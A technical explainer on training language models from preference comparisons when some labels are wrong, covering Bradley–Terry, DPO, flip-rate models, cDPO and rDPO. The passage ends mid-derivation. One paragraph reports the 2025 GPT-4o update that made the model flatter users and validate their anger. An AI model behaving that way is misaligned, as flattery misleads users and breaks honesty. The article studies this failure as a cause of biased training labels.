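# Learning from preference comparisons when some of the labels are wrong

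## How models learn from comparisons, and how a label can be wrong

Preference learning trains an AI system on comparisons. An evaluator picks the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the chosen one more likely. Developers use it when people can recognize quality but cannot write down a rule for it. Most people can pick the more tactful of two replies, for example, even though nobody has a formula for tact. Some of the evaluators' choices, called labels, are wrong. An evaluator might click the wrong button, skim the outputs, or always choose the longer answer. Robust preference learning is the study of how to train well despite wrong labels, and its methods differ mainly in what they assume about how labels go wrong.

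Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt or task, two candidate outputs, and a label recording which output the evaluator preferred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For a chatbot, the two outputs are answers to the same prompt. The evaluator can also be a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that a strong model now picks the preferred output in most of the popular datasets for training language models directly on preference pairs.

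### The Bradley–Terry model

Learning from a label requires some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a reward $r$, a single number for how good the output is, and assumes that an evaluator prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

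The difference in reward is called the margin, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into the probability that an evaluator chooses A. When the true margin is 0, evaluators split evenly. When A is better by 2, they choose it about 88% of the time, and when it is better by 5, more than 99% of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

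In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an evaluator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether two answers are both excellent or both poor. The size of the difference, or margin, is estimated from how often evaluators disagree. Suppose 100 careful people compare A and B, and 88 choose A. Under Bradley–Terry, the other 12 votes are not mistakes but evidence that the margin is 2 rather than 5. If all 100 had chosen A, the data would put no upper limit on the margin.

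True rewards are hidden, so developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score. They choose its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all the pairs, the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the labeled winner, $y_l$ the labeled loser, and $m$ the fitted margin, which is the reward model's estimate of how much better $y_w$ is than $y_l$. A negative $m$ means the reward model scores $y_l$ above $y_w$, contrary to the label.

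### From fitted rewards to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the fitted reward to work. The recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT has three steps. People write example answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. People then compare the model's outputs, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In that last step the developers maximize

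$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step, the reference model. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The evaluators' labels reach the language model only by way of the reward model, so any mistake that the reward model has absorbed becomes part of the target.

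Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible language model scales each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

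with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives the reward for which a given language model would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Estimating $Z(x)$ is expensive, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so it cancels from the margin. What is left is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it likelier than it was under the reference model. The fitted margin $m$ is now the gap between the two implicit rewards, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

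$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a fitted margin of 2 means that the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. If this growth is spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability of each token changes by only about 5%.

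DPO and reward modeling therefore minimize the same function, $-\log \sigma(m)$, and differ only in how they compute the margin $m$. An argument about how a wrong label affects one mostly applies to the other.

### How hard a single pair pulls

Training moves the parameters a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, so for DPO the gradient from one pair is

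$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the direction that makes the labeled winner more likely and the labeled loser less likely. The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$ is the gradient weight, which sets how strongly this pair pushes the model in that direction. This weight equals the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label.

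| Fitted margin $m$ | Probability the model gives to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 | 0.881 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |

This weighting helps when the labels are right, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. But it also gives a wrong label more weight as the model learns the true preference and disagrees with that label more strongly, which *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as aggressive weighting. The weight can never exceed 1, but it gets close when the model strongly disagrees with a wrong label.

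The trouble builds up over time. At the start of DPO training the model is identical to its reference, so, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) spells out, every pair has a fitted margin of 0 and a weight of 1/2. Right and wrong labels pull equally hard, and the right ones win by numbers. Then the model picks up the general pattern, the correctly labeled pairs go quiet, and the wrong ones get louder. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 950 have correct labels and have reached a fitted margin of 5, while 50 have wrong labels and sit at −5. The correct pairs have a combined weight of about 6, the wrong ones about 50. So 5% of the labels now supply almost nine-tenths of the total weight. (Weight is not the whole story, since pairs also differ in which parameters they push on, and scattered errors partly cancel out.)

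Real datasets contain gaps of this size. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fitted ten reward models to a public Anthropic dataset and averaged the fitted margins for each pair. One pair, about how to study for a test, averaged −5.86, and they class its label as incorrect. Another, in which the labeled winner refuses to give out a singer's home address, averaged 9.16. At those margins, the first pair has a gradient weight of 0.997, roughly 9,500 times the second pair's weight of about 0.0001.

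A large negative margin can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the model has not yet learned that case. The loss is computed the same way in both situations, even though training on the label corrects the model only in the second.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Writers on this subject use the word "noise" loosely. Liang and colleagues apply it to both incorrect and ambiguous preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats ambiguity as a separate problem, but its definition of label noise covers both mistakes by annotators and disagreement between them. At least four different problems are involved, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful against another.

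A close call is a pair of answers with a small true margin, and careful evaluators disagree on it without anyone making a mistake. In one example from the dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer is a question about what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other is a question about what kind of program the user wants. The average fitted margin is 0.0027, so either answer is about equally likely to be preferred. It would be odd to call the label wrong, whichever answer the evaluator picked.

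Evaluators with strong but opposing tastes can also split evenly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and evaluators differ on how much detail they want. Some may care a good deal about brevity and others about thoroughness. A Bradley–Terry model with one reward for everybody can only represent this as a small difference in reward, the same as if nobody cared. This limitation comes from using a single reward, and no label needs correcting. Bradley–Terry already predicts that evaluators will split on pairs like these, so disagreement alone doesn't make a label wrong.

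A random flip is a label reversed by chance, with a probability that does not depend on the pair. For example, an annotator may prefer the left-hand answer but click the right-hand button by mistake. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) give the usual formal version, in which each true preference is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, which is below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels would carry no information, and above it the developer would do better to reverse them all.

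The "true preference" in this definition is the evaluator's honest choice, which is not necessarily the output with the higher reward. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the evaluator first forms a preference, which follows Bradley–Terry, and that something outside that judgment may then corrupt the record of it. With a true margin of 2, about 12% of labels go to the lower-reward output before any flip has happened. Random flips are easiest to detect on pairs with a large margin, because honest choices of the lower-reward output become rare as the margin grows, while random flips do not. Christiano and colleagues reasoned this way in 2017, when they built into their reward model a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

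Most people who have done annotation work would expect mistakes to be more likely in some cases than in others. In a pair-dependent error, the probability of a mistake varies with the content of the pair or with the annotator. For example, a tired reader is far more likely to misjudge two long answers about a tax rule, one of which has a wrong figure near the end, than two one-line answers. Xu and colleagues use length as one of their predictors of flipping because long responses are more work to judge. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) instead treats mistakes as concentrated in pairs whose two answers have similar rewards.

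The harm done by wrong labels depends heavily on which pairs they fall on. Suppose evaluators get a fifth of their labels backwards. On a pair with a true margin of 0.2, that shifts the split from 55–45 to 53–47, which hardly anyone would notice. With a true margin of 5, it turns 99–1 into 80–20. Errors mostly on close calls therefore do fairly little harm and are hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. If evaluators instead make mistakes on long or technical answers, the errors can do more harm, because some of those pairs may have one answer that is plainly better.

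A systematic error pushes labels in the same direction whenever some feature is present. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that longer answers look more helpful and that evaluators prefer fluent wrong answers. Lambert mentions that models used as evaluators can prefer text that resembles their own output. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that such feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. Users were rating single answers, but the same preference for agreeable responses would bias comparisons too.

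A systematic error amounts to a second reward added to the true one. The simulated teacher in *ABC-Align* (2026), a program that labels pairs from a known reward, scores outputs by the true reward plus a fixed bias in one direction, with adjustable strength. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by a true margin of 1, but every evaluator adds a bonus of 1.5 to the longer one. The longer answer then leads by 0.5 and wins about 62% of the time. Adding more evaluators with the same bias only makes the wrong result more certain. No single label looks suspicious, because the labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model, but with the wrong reward.

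A dataset doesn't record which of these four causes produced a given label. If a label that strongly contradicts the model is a misclick, dropping it helps. But it may be an honest minority vote, or come from the one evaluator who checked the facts while the rest rewarded fluency, and dropping it would make the model worse. Every method for learning from imperfect comparisons assumes something about which cause is present, so developers have to decide in advance which situation they are probably in. The convenient assumption is often unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly assume a uniform error rate, although errors in preference data typically vary with the prompt.

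## Errors as random flips: adding a flip rate to the likelihood

The oldest way of handling wrong labels assumes that evaluators make mistakes at random, equally often on every pair. Bradley–Terry alone gives the worse output only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of winning when the true rewards differ by 10, and no evaluator is that reliable. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, however large the difference in reward.

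A random answer still matches the evaluator's honest choice half the time, by luck. So a 10% chance of a random answer reverses only 5% of labels, which is a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.05$. To see this in general, let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator honestly prefers A. A label can name A because the evaluator preferred A and nothing went wrong, or because the evaluator preferred B and the label flipped:

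$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If the evaluator instead answers at random with probability $\alpha$, the label is A with probability $\alpha/2 + (1-\alpha)p$. This is the same formula with $\varepsilon = \alpha/2$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives $0.9p + 0.05$. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this expression to keep its reward model from overfitting to mistaken preferences.

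Training on $-\log q$ instead of $-\log p$ gives the mixture likelihood. Statisticians have had it since at least 1988, the date of a version by Copas that Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) cite in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. It also suits evaluators that are models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a language model's choices as a fair coin flip with probability $\alpha$ and as following Bradley–Terry otherwise.

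### What random flips preserve and what they distort

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Flips multiply the distance between each preference probability and 1/2 by $1-2\varepsilon$. This factor is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, so $q$ is above 1/2 exactly when $p$ is, and the majority will pick the better output if enough evaluators compare the same two. Flips do increase the number of votes needed, roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, because they shrink the better output's lead while the random scatter in the vote stays about the same. A flip rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many votes as no flips, 30% about 6 times as many, and 40% about 25 times as many.

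Flips distort the sizes of the margins more. The table shows the effect of a 10% flip rate. The apparent margin, $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, is the margin someone would infer from the labels without knowing about the flips.

| True margin | Honest probability $p$ | Recorded probability $q$ | Apparent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 |
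| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.900 | 2.19 |

Small margins shrink by about a fifth, and large ones cannot exceed $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, here 2.20. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 4. In the flipped data the two steps add up to 2.83, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 2.05, so no assignment of rewards fits all three comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that flips change the log-odds, so an uncorrected fit is biased.

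An uncorrected reward model can even rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose four outputs W, X, Y and Z have true rewards 0, 2, 3 and 4. Evaluators compare Y with X, X with W, and Z with W, thousands of times each, and flip 10% of the labels. The uncorrected model can match all three apparent margins exactly. It puts Z 2.05 above W, and Y 0.78 + 1.42, or about 2.2, above W. It therefore ranks Y above Z, even though most labels favored the better output in every pair compared. The guarantee about order covers only outputs that evaluators compared directly. In a typical language dataset, most pairs of outputs are never compared directly, so the reward model has to infer their order from features they share with other outputs.

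The size of this problem depends on which comparisons are in the data. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, reward is a weighted sum of features and the aim is to recover the weights. Averaged over random flip rates from 10% to 40%, the ordinary DPO loss gave a relative error of 0.632, compared with 0.385 for the mixture likelihood and 0.162 for a fit to the correct labels. But most of the mixture likelihood's improvement was in the overall size of the weights. The error in their direction, measured as an angle, fell only from 0.383 to 0.374, compared with 0.150 for the fit to the correct labels.

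Direction determines which outputs rank higher, so the correction improved the ranking little here. Scale still matters in RLHF, where the developer balances reward against drift from the reference model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer who ignores flips will end up with a model that stays closer to the reference model than the chosen $\beta$ was meant to keep it.

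### How the flip rate changes the gradient

The loss for one pair is now

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -\log\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)\big),$$

with $m$ the fitted margin as before. Given the right $\varepsilon$, its average is lowest when the model's $q$ equals the true $q$ on every pair, which happens only when the model's $p$ equals the true $p$. With enough data, and a model flexible enough to represent the true reward, the fitted margins are therefore undistorted. Chowdhury and colleagues count it as a drawback that this loss, averaged over the flips, differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. It does differ, but its minimum is still in the right place. (Label smoothing and the corrected DPO losses use the same $\varepsilon$ in other ways.)

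Differentiating with respect to $m$, and using $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, gives the gradient weight:

$$w_\varepsilon(m) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the weight is the usual $1-\sigma(m)$. With any positive $\varepsilon$, the weight instead approaches zero on pairs where the model strongly contradicts the label, because as $m$ becomes very negative, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator stays near $\varepsilon$.

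| Fitted margin $m$ | Weight, $\varepsilon = 0$ | Weight, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Weight, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 | 0.430 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.050 |
| −8 | 0.9997 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

A little algebra shows that $w_\varepsilon$ is the probability that the evaluator actually preferred the labeled winner, as estimated after seeing the label, minus the same probability estimated before seeing it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a fitted margin of −5, the model puts this probability at 0.7% before the label arrives. Afterwards it is only 5.7%, because a flip is still the more likely explanation. The weight is the difference, 5 percentage points. The ordinary loss treats every label as certainly correct, so the same label moves the probability from 0.7% to 100%.

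This fixes much of the problem in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, where 50 wrong labels supplied almost nine-tenths of the total weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the combined weight of the wrong labels drops from about 50 to about 5, slightly less than that of the correct pairs.

The drawback is that a correct label can look like a flip. The weight peaks at $m = -\tfrac12\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is −1.1 for a flip rate of 10%. Below that margin, the more wrong the model is about a pair, the less it learns from it. Suppose a model learns early in training that longer answers tend to win, and assigns a margin of −5 to correctly labeled pairs where the shorter answer was better. The ordinary loss would give those pairs almost full weight. With the 10% flip rate they get about a twentieth of that, so the model may keep favoring longer answers.

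The loss is concave for margins below the peak, so it is not convex overall. The ordinary loss is convex in $m$, so when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum, but with the mixture it can. If the developer lets $\varepsilon$ go above 1/2, one bad solution always exists, because reversing every reward and replacing $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Luo and colleagues' method gives each comparison its own reliability weight and has the same symmetry, so they start from an ordinary DPO fit to reach the solution where labels are mostly trusted. This is sensible for a single flip rate too. DPO starts every pair at a margin of 0, so a developer can train with the ordinary loss until the model has learned the broad pattern, then add the correction. But starting from the ordinary fit will not help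 if it has already learned a bad shortcut.

Assuming flips that aren't there also makes the estimates less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, the mixture likelihood had a relative error of 0.311, about twice ordinary DPO's 0.162.

### Estimating the flip rate

The simplest way to set the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is to guess it. Ibarz and colleagues kept the 5% rate implied by Christiano's assumption and observed mistake rates of 5 to 10% among their human annotators, so the guess was reasonable but a little low. In separate tests, simulated mistakes at about these rates had a minor effect in most of their Atari games but significantly harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and therefore few comparisons carry any information to begin with. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, but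 in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

We can also estimate $\varepsilon$ from the labels. The estimate relies on pairs with large margins, where nearly every label that contradicts the margin is a flip, so the rate of contradictions is close to $\varepsilon$. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, where experts compared pairs of diagrams of electron energies in crystals and chose the one with the flatter band. The team fitted a reward to four-fifths of the comparisons, froze it, and estimated the flip rate on the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. They estimated that about 5% of the 3,504 labels were flipped.

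The estimate needs held-out data, because a model that has memorized the wrong labels leaves no contradictions to count, and the estimate comes out too low. The reward model of Okabe and colleagues fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly, wrong labels included. To test their estimator, Okabe and colleagues took 2,714 comparisons labeled by a formula, reversed 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the labels at random, and gave the estimator only the corrupted version.

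If the data contain only close calls, no estimator will separate the flip rate from the margins well. For small margins, the apparent margin is roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the true one, so a high flip rate with large margins looks like a low flip rate with small ones. A margin of 0.4 with no flips gives a 59.9% preference, a margin of 0.5 with 10% flips gives 59.8%, and a margin of 0.8 with 25% flips gives 59.5%. Telling the first two apart would take millions of comparisons. A trusted set helps because it lets us measure directly how often ordinary labels differ from better ones. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate error rates that vary from pair to pair.

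An estimated flip rate also depends on the reward it is measured against. In the crystal study, 21% of the votes disagreed with a standard numerical score for band flatness, so treating that score as the true reward would give a flip rate of 21%. Okabe and colleagues checked this by having ten experts judge the same 200 pairs. If two experts independently disagree with the score at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they should disagree with each other at a rate of $e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$. For 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the observed disagreement was lower than that. The experts shared a criterion that the score lacked, and a more flexible reward could learn it. I would therefore read any estimate of $\varepsilon$ as the share of labels that a particular reward model can't explain, either because the labeler made a mistake or because the model is too rigid to represent the labeler's criteria.

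### How much uncorrected training withstands

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines how ordinary training performs under two kinds of noise when nobody corrects for errors. In mislabeled data, each label flips with a constant probability $\varepsilon$. In uncertain data, the evaluator prefers A to B with probability $\sigma\big((r(A)-r(B))/\omega\big)$, so a larger $\omega$ brings every choice closer to 50/50.

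This sort of uncertainty does fairly little harm to a Bradley–Terry model. Dividing every margin by $\omega$ leaves the margins additive, so the model can still learn the right reward on a smaller scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, though the paper's theory predicts the trend only with more comparisons.

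Im and Li prove a guarantee for mislabeled data in a simplified setting. The model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and there are two possible responses. The embeddings form two clusters on a sphere, and the correct response depends on the cluster. Training adjusts only the last layer. At the start, every pair has the same gradient weight, so the first step follows the average of the embeddings, each with a plus or minus sign set by its label. A flip reverses one sign, so random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the expected average by $1-2\varepsilon$. This shortens it without changing its direction, and the model still separates the clusters in the right place.

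With $N$ samples, embeddings of dimension $d$, and a number $\gamma$ for how tightly each cluster bunches together, the theorem tolerates flip rates up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Below that limit, with high probability, the error rate on new samples is at most $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$ for some constant $c$. With the thousands of dimensions in a modern model, this bound is practically zero unless $\gamma$ is very small. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2, the expected error rises almost linearly to 1/2. For loosely bunched or poorly separated clusters, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as in the voting calculation above.

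The theorem is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about any real dataset. It requires the centers of the two clusters to be more than 156 degrees apart, but it also caps that angle at a value that rises with $N$. Both conditions can hold only when $N$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion samples. The guarantee covers only the early part of training, while the boundary between the clusters has barely turned from its initial direction. The dangerous phase comes later, when the correct pairs contribute little to the gradient and the wrong ones dominate it.

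The experiments are more encouraging than those conditions suggest. Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for two passes through Anthropic datasets about particular behaviors. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and averaged the results over ten runs. Besides DPO, they tried IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average embeddings of positive and negative examples were 18.3 apart, accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were only 5.1 apart, accuracy began a roughly linear decline at a much lower flip rate. All three losses showed the same pattern.

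Separation depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of the same model had larger distances on both behaviors (19.5 and 7.2) and withstood flips best. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest distances (10.3 and 3.3) and did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and using a noise-aware method if it is small. The check takes little compute, but their tests used responses of at most six tokens and scored the model on choosing between two of them, which is a different task from writing a good long answer.

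Uncorrected DPO looks less robust on chatbot answers. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, and had a separate reward model judge its answers. DPO trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of the time against DPO trained on the original labels. Its win rate fell to 41.7% with 20% flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, so performance dropped even at low flip rates. One plausible reason is that differences between two chatbot answers are subtler than a yes or no about a stated behavior, so the pairs are less separated. Another is that written answers depend on the size of the learned margins as well as their sign, and flips shrink the margins even when the ranking stays the same.

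## Label smoothing and corrected losses in direct preference optimization

The two best-known DPO losses that account for a flip rate do not use the mixture likelihood. They compute the ordinary DPO loss twice, once as if the label were right and once as if it were reversed, and then combine the results. Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the two losses, while robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts one from the other, which gives the methods nearly opposite effects.

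Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with fitted margin $m$. Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-m)$. Since $\log\big(\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)\big) = m$, the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m.$$

### Conservative DPO

Label smoothing is an old trick for training classifiers. Instead of telling a classifier that a photo certainly shows a cat, the developer sets the target at, say, 90%, so that the classifier has no reason to become ever more confident. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note. Each label counts as right with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and as reversed with weight $\varepsilon$:

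$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

cDPO is plain DPO plus a small penalty on the margin. Its gradient weight is $1-\sigma(m)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this happens when the model gives the label a probability of 90%, at a margin of 2.20. Beyond that point the weight is negative and training reduces the margin. Plain DPO has no such point, because its loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows.

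Chowdhury and colleagues present cDPO as an approximation to the mixture likelihood. The mixture loss takes the logarithm of an average, and cDPO takes the average of two logarithms. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big] \;\le\; -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The left side is the mixture loss and the right side is the cDPO loss, so reducing the cDPO loss lowers an upper bound on the mixture loss. The bound is tight only near $m = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of −4, the mixture loss is 2.17 and the cDPO loss is 3.62. As the margin becomes more negative, the mixture loss levels off at 2.30, while the cDPO loss keeps rising by about 0.9 per unit of margin. A label that the model strongly contradicts therefore has little effect on training under the mixture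 loss but still has a large effect under cDPO.

### Why smoothing does not undo flips

The flip rate in the formula makes cDPO look like a correction for flips, but it works in the opposite direction. The cDPO loss is what a developer would get, on average, by taking the recorded labels, flipping each one again with probability $\varepsilon$, and training with plain DPO. The evaluators' flips have already moved the honest probability $p$ to $q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. Smoothing applies the same formula to $q$, so the fitted probability $\hat p$ satisfies

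$$\hat p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If the flip rate is 20% and evaluators honestly prefer A 90% of the time on a given pair, the recorded labels favor A 74% of the time. With enough data, plain DPO fits a probability of 0.74 and cDPO fits 0.644. These correspond to margins of 1.05 and 0.59, while the true margin is 2.20, so smoothing is worse than no correction for recovering the true margin.

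The fitted probability stays on the right side of 1/2 for every pair that evaluators compared directly. But like flips, smoothing shrinks large margins more than small ones, so it can worsen errors in ranking outputs that nobody compared with each other. In the earlier example of four outputs with a flip rate of 10%, plain training wrongly put Y about 0.15 above Z. With cDPO, this error grows to 0.23, even though every margin in the data shrinks.

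There is still a case for cDPO, because the calculation above assumes that each pair has many labels, or at least that the model can't memorize individual ones. In a typical language dataset each pair has a single label, and a large model that passes over the data several times can fit nearly all of them. Plain DPO then keeps raising the margins on the wrong labels along with the right ones. cDPO stops them all at 2.20 (for $\varepsilon = 0.1$), which limits how confidently the model can learn a mistake. I think cDPO makes more sense as a guard against overconfidence, with $\varepsilon$ as a hyperparameter to tune, than as a model of how labels go wrong.

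### Robust DPO: a loss that is right on average

To correct for flipped labels, we need a loss that we can compute from the recorded labels but that equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues used this approach, known as the method of unbiased estimators, for classifiers in *Learning with noisy labels* (2013). Chowdhury and colleagues, including Natarajan, applied it to DPO.

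Let $m$ be the fitted margin in favor of the output that the evaluator honestly preferred, and let $f$ be the loss we are looking for. The evaluator's choice survives with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the loss is then $f(m)$. Otherwise the label flips and the loss is $f(-m)$. The average has to equal the clean loss, for either sign of the margin:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f(m) + \varepsilon\,f(-m) = \ell(m),$$
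$$\varepsilon\,f(m) + (1-\varepsilon)\,f(-m) = \ell(-m).$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. Multiply the upper one by $1-\varepsilon$ and the lower one by $\varepsilon$, then subtract. The $f(-m)$ terms cancel, and $f(m)$ is left with the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by it gives the rDPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

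To check that it is unbiased, average it over the flip:

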